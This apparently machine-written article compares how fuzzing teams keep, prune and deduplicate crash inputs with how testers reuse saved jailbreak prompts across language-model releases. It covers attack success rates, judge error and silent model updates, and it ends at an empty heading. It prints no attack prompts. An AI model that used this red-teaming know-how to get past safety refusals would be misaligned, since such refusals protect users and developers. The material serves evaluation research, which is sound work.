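# Reusing saved crash inputs across software versions and saved adversarial prompts across model releases

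## What gets saved in fuzzing and in language-model testing

In fuzzing, a tool tests a program by running it on many generated or altered inputs and watching for crashes and other errors. Testers save the inputs that crashed the program, along with others that proved useful, and run them again when the program changes. People who test large language models similarly write or generate adversarial prompts, which make a model do what its developer trained it not to do, and save the ones that work. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets past a refusal. When the developer updates or replaces the model, it is unclear how useful the saved prompts still are.

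Software testers have lived with the corresponding problem for longer, and some of their practice carries over to models.

### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of a program's code each input reaches and use that record to decide which inputs to keep. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes the procedure as a loop. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, or seeds. It picks one, alters it (by flipping a bit, say) and runs the program on the result. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the error and the input. If the program doesn't fail but the input reaches code that no input in the pool had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and can alter it again in later rounds. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards the input.

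In fuzzing, a small piece of code called a fuzz target, or harness, passes each generated input to the part of the program under test. Sanitizers are checks compiled into the program that catch errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as a read past the end of a buffer.

A toy example in *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, shows why inputs that don't cause a crash are worth keeping. The target is a parser that crashes if the first three bytes of its input are "HI!", which it checks one at a time in nested tests. Three random bytes have a one in 256³ chance of matching, or about one in 16.8 million. A fuzzer that saves any input that reaches new code can find the bytes one at a time. An input that begins with "H" reaches the second test, so the fuzzer keeps it. It then alters that input until the second byte is also right, which is roughly a one-in-256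 guess each time, and does the same for the third.

In the run shown in the manual, the coverage count rose in four steps from 2 to 6 over the first 1,696 inputs. By then the pool held five inputs totaling ten bytes. At the 1,832nd input, the fuzzer replaced one of them with a shorter input that gave the same coverage. The next event in the log is the crash, and libFuzzer saved the three bytes that caused it, "HI!", to a separate file with a name beginning "crash-".

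### Two collections under one name

The toy run leaves two kinds of files. The fuzzer keeps harmless inputs such as "H" and "HI" because together they reach as much of the code as possible. These inputs make up the coverage corpus. "HI!" is a crash reproducer, a saved input that triggers one known bug. Each crash reproducer comes from a harmless saved input, and in AFL, an older fuzzer, a tester can trace every crash back to that input.

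People use the word "corpus" both for inputs saved for their coverage and for inputs saved because they cause crashes. In Google's *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz, its fuzzing system, a corpus is usually a minimal set of inputs with maximal coverage, and an input that causes a crash is called a "testcase". Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, a guide for open-source projects, also describes the ideal seed corpus as a minimal set with maximal coverage, but it recommends continuing to add inputs that trigger bugs or once did.

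Tools also differ in how they separate saved failures from inputs saved for coverage. The fuzzer built into the programming language Go puts inputs that reach new code into a "generated corpus", which it uses only while fuzzing. It writes failing inputs to the "seed corpus" among the project's test files, which the ordinary test command runs every time, so a Go seed corpus is partly a collection of old crashes. The smart-contract toolkit Foundry has a command, described in the *fuzz corpus* part of its manual, that replays saved failures by default and coverage entries only if the user adds a flag naming their directory. A user who forgets the flag may get a clean result without having replayed the coverage entries.

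The mix-up matters because the two collections age differently. A coverage corpus is valuable for the code its inputs reach together. As it grows, many inputs become redundant, and testers can prune those that add no coverage beyond what the others reach. A reproducer is tied to one bug. *Corpus and Regression Testing*, the manual page of another fuzzing tool, Vitiate, describes crash files as "permanent regression guards" that belong in version control.

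Pruning by coverage can delete saved crash inputs. For example, if a long name overruns a buffer and the developer fixes the bug by making the buffer bigger, a file with a long name and a file with a short one may now run through the same code. A tool that prunes only by coverage may then delete the file with the long name.

Reproducers can also become outdated, and this is harder to detect than in a coverage corpus. Suppose the toy format changes so that the second byte must be "O". The bug is still there, and "HO!" triggers it, but "HI!" now runs without a crash, just as it would if someone had fixed the bug. The change also makes the coverage corpus less effective, but the tester can see its coverage drop.

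### Adversarial prompts, success rates and judges

In language-model testing, the saved item is a prompt. A judge, which can be a person or a model, classifies the response as a successful or failed attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful, and it means little unless the tester states the criterion for success.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) changed its criterion for a successful attack between two versions of the paper. The first version counted every response that was not a refusal. The second counts a response only if the judge labels it both non-refusing and harmful, and reports the older measure separately as the non-refusal rate. For Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, the attack success rate is 33.7% and the non-refusal rate is 68.7%. For Gemma 4, the figures are 12.3% and 33.9%. The difference between the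 two rates is the share of responses that did not refuse but that the judge did not label harmful.

Early jailbreak studies often used a still cruder rule, counting any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six later judges with human labels. These judges use different criteria. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates other answers for how convincing and specific they are. JailbreakRadar accepts an incomplete or fictionalised answer if it is relevant and adds something of substance. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one. On a set of 330 responses with refusals already removed, the judge from JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human labellers had rejected about one in three of the responses it counted as successes. JADES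 did best, with false positive rates of 3.9% on that set and 5.8% on another.

Even the best of those error rates is awkward for anyone holding old prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if α is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Set α to zero and the FPR remains. A collection that had stopped working altogether could still show a success rate of around 4% to 6% under the best judge Mu tested, if the judge's error rate held on the new responses. (It would probably be lower where most of them are plain refusals.) Small success rates on old prompts need a human reader before they mean anything.

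The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If a prompt works with probability p on one try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used 392 sampled responses per request for one method and one for its rival. The paper reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively, and concluded that its own method, the first, was more effective. A tester who tried each prompt ten times on the old model and once on the new one would make the same mistake of comparing success rates from unequal numbers of tries.

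### How models change

A program's versions are usually easy to tell apart, and the people who depend on it choose when to upgrade. Models change in at least three ways that need to be tracked.

The most obvious change to a model is a new release, which has new weights (the numbers that training sets) and normally a new name. A newer release is not necessarily more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness both improved and declined between releases, and that the changes were uneven across categories of harm.

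Providers also change models without renaming them. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), they update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the address that customers call stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might have expected the most stability. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain suspected because two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two did not reply. The causes could include further training, weights stored at lower precision to save money, or a new system prompt,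 which is the set of standing instructions that a provider puts ahead of the user's message. In 2025, users of the Grok chatbot on X received a modified system prompt in three separate incidents.

The provider may also leave the model unchanged but change a filter in front of it, a separate program that blocks requests it classes as harmful. A saved prompt can then stop working even though the model would still have complied, and a tester who sees only the final answer has trouble telling whether the model or the filter changed. The one-letter probe would not help, because an "x" contains nothing harmful for the filter to block.

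### What a saved failure is for

A saved failure can do four different jobs, and an old one may be fine for one of them and worthless for another.

The most obvious use of a saved input is as a regression check, run after each change to see whether the old failure has come back. If a tester gives libFuzzer a list of files, it reruns them without fuzzing. For systems built on language models, *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh one. It pairs this with a statistic, the share of requests for which the type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate, authorise an action) differs between consecutive versions. This statistic would detect a refusal that becomes a harmful answer, but not a harmless answer that becomes a harmful one, because the type of outcome stays the same. Over time, a saved input starts to pass the regression check because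 its exact bytes or wording no longer reach the weakness, which may still be there.

The same item can also be a starting point for new search. The security researcher Ben Hawkes, in Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus*, recommends using files from old bug reports as seeds, since many of them have already triggered undefined behaviour. A file can still be a useful seed after it stops causing the original crash, provided it still gets deep into the code. The danger is that the search stays close to old failures and leaves new features untested.

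Testers also treat a saved failure on one model as evidence that the next version may have the same weakness. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two models are, and even similar training doesn't guarantee that they share a weakness, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates.

Last, a tester can run the whole collection and treat the success rate as a measure of overall robustness. Purpose-built benchmarks do something similar. The method behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) began by running ordinary safety prompts and adversarially transformed versions of them, and reporting the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Those prompts were chosen to represent a range of hazards, whereas each prompt in a folder of saved failures is there because it once worked on some model. Chouldechova and colleagues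 distinguish red teaming that yields an existence proof, an example showing that a bad behaviour can happen, from red teaming that yields a measurement, which requires a stated population of attack goals. Saved failures are existence proofs. Once a developer has trained against them, the score improves whether or not the model handles unsaved prompts any better. Using an old collection this way is tempting because it produces a single number, but of the four jobs it is the one such a collection does worst.

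### Where programs and models differ

A program gives the same result on the same input far more often than a model does, partly because testers work to make it repeatable. LLVM advises making fuzz targets as deterministic as possible, if necessary with a special build that always starts the random number generator from the same value. Still, Ding and Le Goues counted 13% of 23,907 fuzzing bugs as flaky, meaning they did not reproduce reliably. For timeouts, the figure was 30%. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger data set and reports that about 98.8% of bugs reproduced in the median Rust project.

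A language model's responses vary by design, because the software normally draws each next token at random from a list of probabilities. Those probabilities also vary with the other requests in the batch and the hardware serving them, which an outside tester can't control. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports experiments that included ten responses to each prompt. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got both the lowest and the highest possible scores. A single failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a saved prompt has stopped working.

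A crash is also easy to recognise, because the process dies or a sanitizer prints an error. Slow inputs are a borderline case. Go treats an input as a failure if it takes longer than one second, while libFuzzer waits 1,200 seconds by default. Still, nobody has to interpret the output, whereas a language model's response has to be judged, and judges can disagree. When Mitra had a larger model re-judge 52 stored responses, it agreed with the smaller judge on whether the model had refused in 96.2% of cases, but it confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the smaller judge had labelled harmful. Careful set-ups do better but don't eliminate disagreement. The automated judging in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples.

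Finally, a software bug can be traced to specific code. ClusterFuzz can narrow down the range of commits (recorded changes to the source) in which a bug first appeared, and later the range in which it went away, so a developer can examine those changes to see why the reproducer no longer causes a crash. A model's failure can't be traced to a line of code in this way. Further training typically shifts all the weights at once, as Chauvin and colleagues note, and training in one domain can alter answers in another. When a saved prompt stops working on a new model, the developer may not be able to tell whether anyone fixed the underlying problem.

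## How fuzzing services keep and share saved inputs

ClusterFuzz can narrow a bug down to a range of commits because it keeps the input that caused the crash and old builds to run it on. For open-source projects, it does this through OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016. According to *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs*, by Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz had reported nearly 30,000 bugs to more than 340 projects by April 2021. Nobody can manage saved inputs by hand at that scale, so the process is almost entirely automated.

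### Seeds and the working corpus

The first inputs come from a project's developers, who put sample files in a zip archive beside the compiled fuzz target. The archive follows the naming rule in Google's *libFuzzer and AFL*, and ClusterFuzz passes its files to the fuzzer as seeds. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues found that only 135 of OSS-Fuzz's 363 projects supplied seeds. The median collection had 36 files, but a few were huge. The largest, with 62,726 files, belonged to Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks. Removing exact copies left 31,234 files, and pruning by coverage left 145.

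Chromium's *libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz Integration* distinguishes the seed corpus from the general, or working, corpus. The fuzzer reads from both but saves the inputs it finds only to the working corpus, which is in a separate directory. A daily pruning job can delete files from the working corpus, but the seed corpus is read-only, so a developer can keep an old crash reproducer permanently by adding it to the seeds. Google also suggests replaying the seeds in the project's ordinary regression tests, with sanitizers on, using a small driver program that runs each file without fuzzing.

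Google stores each target's working corpus online and makes a zipped backup every day. According to Google's *Accessing Corpora*, only the project's listed contacts can access the corpus. The backups mainly make the files faster to download, but a project could also use a recent one to recover an input that pruning had removed.

Inputs also move between targets. A diagram in *ClusterFuzz* (Arya and Chang, 2019) shows fuzzing machines downloading the working corpus and sending back files that reached new code. It also shows "cross-pollination" with other corpora, which means using one target's corpus to enlarge another's. This makes most sense when two libraries read the same format. An odd PNG file that a fuzzer took a week to find for one image decoder may reach new code in a second decoder on the first try. Arya and Chang, who both worked on ClusterFuzz at Google, don't explain how the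 service chooses which corpora to combine.

### What happens to a crash

When an input crashes the target, ClusterFuzz checks for duplicates by comparing a signature taken from the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. It then minimises the input by removing pieces as long as what remains still triggers the same bug. Shorter inputs are easier to understand and tend to reproduce the bug more reliably.

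ClusterFuzz then uses bisection to narrow down when the bug appeared. It runs the reproducer on a build from the middle of the possible period, discards the half that the result rules out, and repeats. Searching a thousand builds takes about ten runs, with no extra compiling, because ClusterFuzz reuses the builds it made for fuzzing. According to Arya and Chang, about 40% of OSS-Fuzz bugs were regressions, meaning that a later change had broken working code.

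Abreu and colleagues added automatic bisection to the service that fuzzes Google's internal code. Although developers already had instructions for bisecting bugs themselves, they fixed bugs in Google's own code 2.23 times faster on average when the report included the suspect change, and marked duplicates four times faster. Bugs that bisect cleanly may also be easier to fix, which could explain some of the difference. The team stopped reporting bisection results for inputs that ran too slowly or used too much memory, because an old change might have brought the running time to 95% of the limit and a later, harmless one might have added the last 5%.

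ClusterFuzz then files a report, usually only if the crash is reproducible, and keeps re-testing the crash. The fuzzing can run on cheap cloud machines that may shut down at any moment, but checks on whether a bug still reproduces run on machines that stay up, according to Google's *Architecture* page for ClusterFuzz. Each day the service tests the reproducers from open reports on a new build. Once a crash no longer occurs, the service can bisect again to find the commit that stopped it, and it closes the report. The internal service also reopens a bug if a developer closed it and the reproducer still crashes. OSS-Fuzz makes the report public after it has verified the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first, according to Google's *Architecture* page for OSS-Fuzz.

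The daily test can also mark an unfixed bug as fixed, as it would with "HI!" after the change to the toy format. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a developer renaming an entry that the faulty code looks up by name. The fuzzer eventually finds the new name and reports what looks like a new bug, and bisection identifies the renaming as the cause. The team considered such cases too rare to be worth handling. Arya and Chang also warn that an unrelated patch sometimes makes a crash go away.

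### Trading inputs between kernels

syzkaller is a fuzzer for operating-system kernels. Its saved inputs are short programs, each a sequence of requests to the kernel. A process called a manager runs the fuzzing of one kernel build, and a team may have several managers testing different kernels, or the same kernel with different options. They can trade through a server called syz-hub. In the set-up described in syzkaller's *Connecting several managers via Hub*, each manager works through its own corpus before it connects and starts exchanging programs. Managers can exchange crash reproducers through the hub too, which gives a crash found on one kernel a quick trial on the others.

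Each manager runs the programs it receives and minimises them again for its own kernel, because a program that reached new code on the sender's kernel may reach nothing new on the receiver's. It may also call a feature that the receiver's kernel lacks.

This re-testing takes time, and syzkaller's developers found that they had been sharing too much. In a February 2026 mailing-list thread in *syz-hub*, Baerts (2026), Matthieu Baerts had three or four machines running managers with different kernel options and wanted to import the large corpus from syzbot, a public service that runs syzkaller continuously and looks for fixes missing from older kernels. Dmitry Vyukov, syzkaller's author, advised merging it into each manager's own corpus and letting the managers cut it down again. He also recalled that traffic between syzbot's instances had once been "too high (unuseful)", so the hub now sends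 programs to other managers only once per manager restart.

Vyukov was speaking from memory and gave no figures. The rule suits syzbot, whose managers restart regularly (at most once a day, as Vyukov remembered), and Baerts, who restarts each manager about once a week with an updated kernel. It would suit a manager left running for months much less well.

### Pruning as a set-cover problem

Sharing works only if the receiver can get rid of what it doesn't need. The aim of pruning is to find the smallest group of inputs that together reach everything the full corpus reaches, which mathematicians call a set-cover problem. Suppose a program has six regions of code, leaving out the parts that every input runs, and a corpus of five inputs:

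| Input | Regions reached |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 4 |
| E | 6 |

Together, A and B reach all six regions, so an ideal tool would keep those two and delete the rest. This is easy to see with five inputs, but finding the smallest set that reaches every region is NP-hard in general, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

Many tools use a greedy method. At each step, the tool picks the input that covers the most regions still uncovered. Here it takes C first, because C covers four regions. It then needs either A or D to cover region 1, and either B or E to cover region 6. The tool ends up with three inputs when two would be enough, and which three it keeps depends on how it breaks ties.

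In *RandSet*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a limit on how many extra inputs a greedy method can keep. With m regions to cover, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the size of the smallest possible set. That is 2.45 times for six regions and about 9.8 times for ten thousand. Greedy tools can come much closer in practice. Herrera and colleagues built OptiMin, which uses a solver to find the smallest set of inputs that keeps all the coverage. Minset, an older greedy tool, kept only five more files than OptiMin on average, and 37 more in the worst case, where OptiMin kept 569.

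The definition of coverage makes a bigger difference. AFL's pruning tool, afl-cmin, kept about nine times as many files as OptiMin. It also counts roughly how often an input runs a piece of code, so it can keep both an input that goes around a loop a hundred times and one that goes around twice.

Any of these definitions can miss the value of input D, which reaches nothing that A and B don't reach between them but is the only input that reaches both region 1 and region 4. If region 1 frees a block of memory and region 4 uses it, D is the only saved input close to triggering the bug. A tool that tracks only individual regions has no basis for selecting D. Herrera and colleagues therefore call pruning by code coverage a form of "lossy compression".

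### The Bitcoin Core corpus

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running a Bitcoin node, keeps its fuzzing inputs in a public repository and replays them in its automated tests. In August 2020, a contributor suggested removing large, slow inputs whose coverage smaller ones could match (practicalswift, 2020, *Consider pruning corpus to speed up the Bitcoin Core CI fuzzing job?*). The project already used libFuzzer's merge option to add new inputs, but merging never deletes a file, so the first input to reach a piece of code stays even after someone finds a much smaller one. To remove the larger one, the developers would have to merge the old inputs into an empty directory.

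Others in the discussion worried about losing useful inputs. A developer called sipa pointed out that the corpus had grown over many versions of the code, so it might contain inputs that had once helped the fuzzer get close to a bug and could help again if someone reintroduced it. Another developer, MarcoFalke, raised the problem of input D. Bitcoin's script interpreter keeps a stack of values as it runs, so its behaviour depends on what happened earlier, which coverage doesn't record. The right inputs to keep could also differ between sanitizers and processor types.

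Someone suggested moving the old inputs to a separate folder. MarcoFalke doubted that this would matter in practice, since nearly everyone used the same kind of fuzzer with the same coverage statistics. By January 2021, replaying the whole corpus took more than two hours of processor time. The project had to either prune the corpus or cut back its tests, and it chose to prune.

The developers now prune the corpus around the time they split off a new release branch, according to *Add fuzz input maintenance docs to the readme* (dergoegge, 2023). They run the pruning script twice on the same corpus and compare the results. In March 2025, *Delete nonreduced fuzz inputs* (maflcko, 2025) reported that the corpus had shrunk from 5.8 GB to 2.7 GB, with about 125,000 files deleted. The two runs differed on 3,737 files, which was one of the best results so far. maflcko posted figures under the same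 title for August 2024 (maflcko, 2024) and again in September 2025.

| Pruning | Size before | Size after | Files deleted (approx.) | Files on which a second run differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 4.0 GB | 1.7 GB | 100,000 | 7,678 |
| March 2025 | 5.8 GB | 2.7 GB | 125,000 | 3,737 |
| September 2025 | 6.2 GB | 2.9 GB | 145,000 | 13,428 |

After each of the first two prunings, the corpus had more than doubled by the next one.

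Two runs can disagree because the same input doesn't always reach the same code. Suppose B reaches region 6 only when two threads run in a certain order. If B reaches it in the first run but not the second, the script needs only A and B the first time but has to keep E as well the second time. This problem is severe in kernels. In a bug report on syzkaller, *pkg/fuzzer*, a developer found that saved programs reproduced their coverage 84.5% of the time after four trial runs each, and that a fifth raised this only to 86%.

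Unstable coverage also makes it hard to tell whether pruning has reduced coverage. dergoegge wrote in a draft of the maintenance instructions that coverage should not drop "significantly" after pruning. maflcko objected that it shouldn't drop at all because the code stays the same, which is right in principle. But when a reviewer compared coverage before and after the March 2025 pruning, a few files showed slightly lower function coverage. The reviewer attributed this to instability, though a small real loss would have looked the same, and the project accepted the change.

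Fuzzing engines also measure coverage differently. In July 2024, dergoegge complained in *Minimize fuzz corpora with all fuzz engines used for fuzzing* that the script pruned only with libFuzzer, although the project also fuzzed with other engines. AFL++, the successor to AFL, records coverage in its own way, so if it had saved an input for a distinction that libFuzzer doesn't record, the script would treat that input as redundant.

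In August 2024, maflcko pruned the corpus with a version of the script that also used AFL's tool, and the result differed from the libFuzzer-only version in about 40,000 files. Two runs of the new script differed from each other in fewer than 8,000 files, so the choice of engines changed the result about five times as much as chance did. The 2025 prunings also combined separate selections made with AFL's tool, with libFuzzer alone and with libFuzzer plus sanitizers.

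### Do smaller corpora find more bugs?

Herrera and colleagues used more than 33 processor-years of fuzzing to test how the choice of starting files affects results. They collected about a million usable files in 14 formats, mostly from the web. They then fuzzed a range of programs starting from the full collection, several pruned versions of it, a nearly empty file and, where one existed, the benchmark's own seed set. They ran thirty 18-hour trials of each combination. The pruned collections generally did better than the full collection and the nearly empty file. The choice of pruning tool made no statistically significant difference.

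The full collection performed poorly mainly because of its size. For guetzli, a program that compresses JPEG images, it held 120,000 pictures, and AFL got through fewer than one per second. Running each picture once would have taken nearly 40 hours. AFL never started altering the pictures, and it missed a bug that it found with every pruned collection.

A smaller corpus was not better for every bug. In the XML library libxml2, both fuzzers found one bug when they started from the full collection, and AFL took under nine hours on average. Neither found it from any of the pruned corpora, though both found it from the seeds supplied with the benchmark. Pruning had removed something useful for reaching that bug, even though the pruned corpora preserved the measured coverage.

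The researchers pruned these starting collections once. A corpus also grows during fuzzing, often to tens of thousands of inputs, and the fuzzer must repeatedly choose which one to alter next. Xie and colleagues argue that choosing from a fixed pruned subset is a mistake, because the fuzzer returns to the same few inputs even when it is stuck. Their tool, RandSet, draws a new random subset each round. Every subset still covers everything the full corpus covers, by a measure that focuses on the boundary between explored and unexplored code. In the five-input example, the fuzzer might choose between A and B in one round and among C, D and E in the next, so D could be chosen.

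The subsets averaged 4.03% of the corpus on one group of programs and 5.99% on another. RandSet reached 16.58% more code than ordinary AFL++ on the first group and 3.57% more on the second. On Magma, a benchmark made by putting known bugs back into real programs, it triggered up to seven more bugs than the best existing fuzzer. RandSet also changes how coverage is measured, so these results don't isolate the effect of randomness. They suggest that a fuzzer can work from a small part of its corpus at a time without discarding the rest.

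### Choices for a team with its own corpus

A team that runs several targets does better to send inputs between them at intervals and let each receiver keep those that add coverage on its own build. Sharing everything all the time is wasteful, as syzbot's traffic showed, and the sender's coverage can't be used as a filter because it doesn't show which inputs are new to the receiver. The targets don't need to accept the same format. In a feature request for Go's built-in fuzzer, a developer described two tests of the same code, one taking binary data and the other text. Converting one test's saved inputs into the other's format turned up new issues.

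A team that fuzzes with several engines should prune with all of them, using builds with and without sanitizers. Combining their selections makes the corpus larger and pruning slower. Bitcoin Core's script took about four hours in March 2025, which is not long for a job done twice a year. ClusterFuzz users have less choice. According to its documentation, AFL can't be used for pruning, and people who fuzz with AFL should also run libFuzzer. LibFuzzer's measure of coverage then determines which of the inputs AFL found are kept.

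Pruning saves running time more than storage, so a team can prune the corpus it replays every day and keep the older inputs elsewhere. Bitcoin Core's deleted files remain in its repository's history, although someone would have to look for them. An occasional long run on the full archive would retest inputs like D.

Fuzzing services should keep crash reproducers separately from the pruned set. Herrera and colleagues found the best evidence for this by accident, while testing the part of PHP that reads the data cameras store in photographs, one of their Magma targets. Pruning had reduced 120,000 pictures from the web to two, because hardly any contained unusual camera data. The 60 files supplied with Magma included regression tests for three old bugs that the benchmark had reintroduced, and those tests triggered all three bugs immediately, unaltered. From every other starting point, including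 the full 120,000 pictures, the fuzzers never found two of the three.

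## Deciding which saved failures are duplicates

A fuzzer usually finds the same bug more than once. By November 2020, syzbot had produced more than 10 million crash reports for the Linux kernel and filed them under 8,071 titles, according to *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* by Mu, Wu and colleagues. Each title is a guess that the crashes under it come from one bug. A team with saved crashes has to make the same kind of guess before it can count the bugs or choose which reproducers to keep.

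A tester may count one bug as several, and developers then waste time on the duplicates. Grouping different bugs as one does more damage to a saved collection, because anyone who keeps only one input per group may delete the only input that triggers one of the other bugs.

### Signatures from stack traces

A stack trace lists the functions that were in progress when a program crashed. The function that was running is at the top, and each function is followed by the one that called it. Each entry is called a frame. To turn a stack trace into a signature, a tool removes frames that belong to the sanitizer, the fuzzer or standard libraries, because those appear in unrelated crashes. It also drops details that change from run to run, such as memory addresses. It then takes the function names from the top few remaining frames, often adds the type of error, and joins or hashes the result. Crashes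 with the same signature count as duplicates.

The hard part is choosing how many frames to take. Suppose an image viewer crashes on three saved files, with these stacks:

| Frame | Crash 1 | Crash 2 | Crash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | copy_bytes | copy_bytes | copy_bytes |
| 2 | read_title | read_title | read_palette |
| 3 | read_header | read_header | read_header |
| 4 | open_image | make_thumbnail | open_image |
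| 5 | main | main | main |

Crashes 1 and 2 both happen because read_title doesn't check the length of a title before copying it. Crash 3 comes from a separate mistake in read_palette. A one-frame signature is copy_bytes for all three, so the tester counts one bug instead of two. A three-frame signature correctly separates crash 3 from the others. With a five-frame signature, the tester counts three bugs, because crashes 1 and 2 also get different signatures: the viewer reached the faulty code once while opening an image and once while making a thumbnail.

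Researchers measure the two errors separately. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so merging different bugs lowers it. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that fall in the group with the most crashes from their bug, so splitting a bug across groups lowers it. The one-frame grouping has a purity of 2/3 and an inverse purity of 1, while the five-frame grouping has a purity of 1 and an inverse purity of 2/3. An F-measure combines the two in one score.

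Three frames happen to work for the image viewer. If the program called copy_bytes through two layers of wrapper functions, a three-frame signature would merge all the crashes. If a second function could call read_title, the same signature would split the title bug in two. Tools differ in how many frames they use. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fuzzer CERT BFF uses five, honggfuzz uses seven, and afl-collect, which sorts AFL's crashes, uses all of them.

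In September 2022, alexcrichton (2022) reported in *Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue* that ClusterFuzz had merged two unrelated bugs in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. One reply explained that the heuristic relied on the top three stack entries and that the team planned to revisit it. Another showed that ClusterFuzz had skipped most of the frames from Rust's standard library but had included in the signature a generic message that two values were not equal, which both crashes had produced. The person replying saw no way to separate the two bugs without also splitting real duplicates and filing more unwanted reports.

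alexcrichton then proposed a change to Rust's fuzzing library that would give each fuzz target a frame of its own. This had a cost too, as a further reply pointed out: if several targets in a project hit the same bug, ClusterFuzz might now file it several times.

The three-frame rule may have changed. An old Chromium report template shows three frames under "Crash State", but Google's glossary defines a crash state only as a signature generated from the stack trace, without giving the number of frames.

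Three-frame signatures are still used elsewhere. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores language models by how many distinct crashes they can cause in open-source programs, and identifies each crash by its error type and up to three function names. The benchmark runs every input three times and rejects it if the signature varies, as it can when a function calls itself until memory runs out. A bug that can be reached by several routes may count several times, which Sheng and colleagues accept because checking root causes by hand would be impractical. On one challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 signatures, which could be 11 bugs or far fewer, and two smaller models produced none. The benchmark limits the effect of duplicates by counting at most three signatures per challenge.

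### Why no depth is right

The stack shows where the program was when it crashed, but the mistake may have happened earlier, in a function that has since returned. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of root causes are on the stack at the time of the crash. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) cites a finding that when a fix changed a function in the trace, that function was among the top ten frames about 90% of the time. A signature built from three frames can therefore miss the faulty function even when it is on the stack, and for about one bug in five, adding more frames won't help because the function isn't there.

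*FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test device firmware, gives an example of each error. In one, a hardware interrupt arrives slightly later than before, so the program runs an extra function and one bug gets two signatures. In the other, two different buffers can overflow into the same variable. The program crashes only when it uses that variable, so both bugs crash in the same place.

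A crash's signature can also depend on the contents of memory. *InterceptFuzz* (2026) lists four crash signatures in OpenThread, a networking program, that share a call path and probably a root cause. The program reads malformed records past the end of a buffer, and the type of the first record it reads there determines the crash's signature.

Developers can patch the rules as such cases turn up. Mozilla does this for the crash reports it collects. *Signature Generation*, part of the manual for Socorro, its crash-report system, calls the process "finicky" and describes constant adjustments. These changes help with known patterns, but each one can also move old crashes into different groups.

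### Duplicates in the Linux kernel

syzbot's rule is simpler than any of these. It puts two crashes under one title if the same function crashed with the same type of error. To find out how often this splits a bug, Mu and colleagues collected every report that syzbot listed as fixed between September 2017 and November 2020, which came to 3.24 million crashes under 2,526 titles. They linked titles that the same patch had closed and then checked the links by hand. The 2,526 titles turned out to cover 1,686 bugs, and 1,191 titles (47.1%) shared a bug with at least one other.

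That percentage includes the one report per bug that the developers needed. The 1,191 titles covered 351 bugs, so 840 titles, or a third of the total, were unnecessary.

Bugs with several titles took longer to close and involved more developers. Some developers who had seen only part of a bug's behaviour wrote patches that fixed only part of the bug.

Five kernel experts then examined a sample of 375 reports, which reduced to 120 bugs. They identified six causes of duplication:

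- Different inputs can make one mistake show up as different crashes. In one case, an arithmetic overflow gave a buffer the wrong size, which could lead to either a page fault or an out-of-bounds access.
- Threads can run in a different order.
- The layout of memory can vary between runs.
- Different sanitizers can detect the same bug in different ways.
- Kernel versions and branches differ.
- The compiler can inline a function, copying its code into the function that calls it, so that a different name appears in the report.

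Most of these differences disappear if a tester reruns the saved inputs under the same conditions. For each pair of reports, Mu and colleagues ran each report's reproducer on the kernel named in the other, with the same sanitizers for both. They also made memory allocation more predictable, inserted delays to bring out different thread orders, and compared the text of the input programs. Together, these methods found 80% of duplicate pairs and wrongly matched 0.01% of the other pairs. All the false matches came from comparing the text of the inputs. At that rate, a collection of 2,526 titles, which form about 3.2 million pairs, would give about 300 false matches.

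The study left out the opposite error, in which one title covers several bugs, because syzbot eventually exposes it. After developers fix one of the bugs, syzbot keeps fuzzing and reports the others under the old title. This happened with a title that covered memory leaks in several drivers. But a team that only reruns saved reproducers won't see the second bug again if it deleted that bug's input as a duplicate.

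### Grouping crashes by their fix

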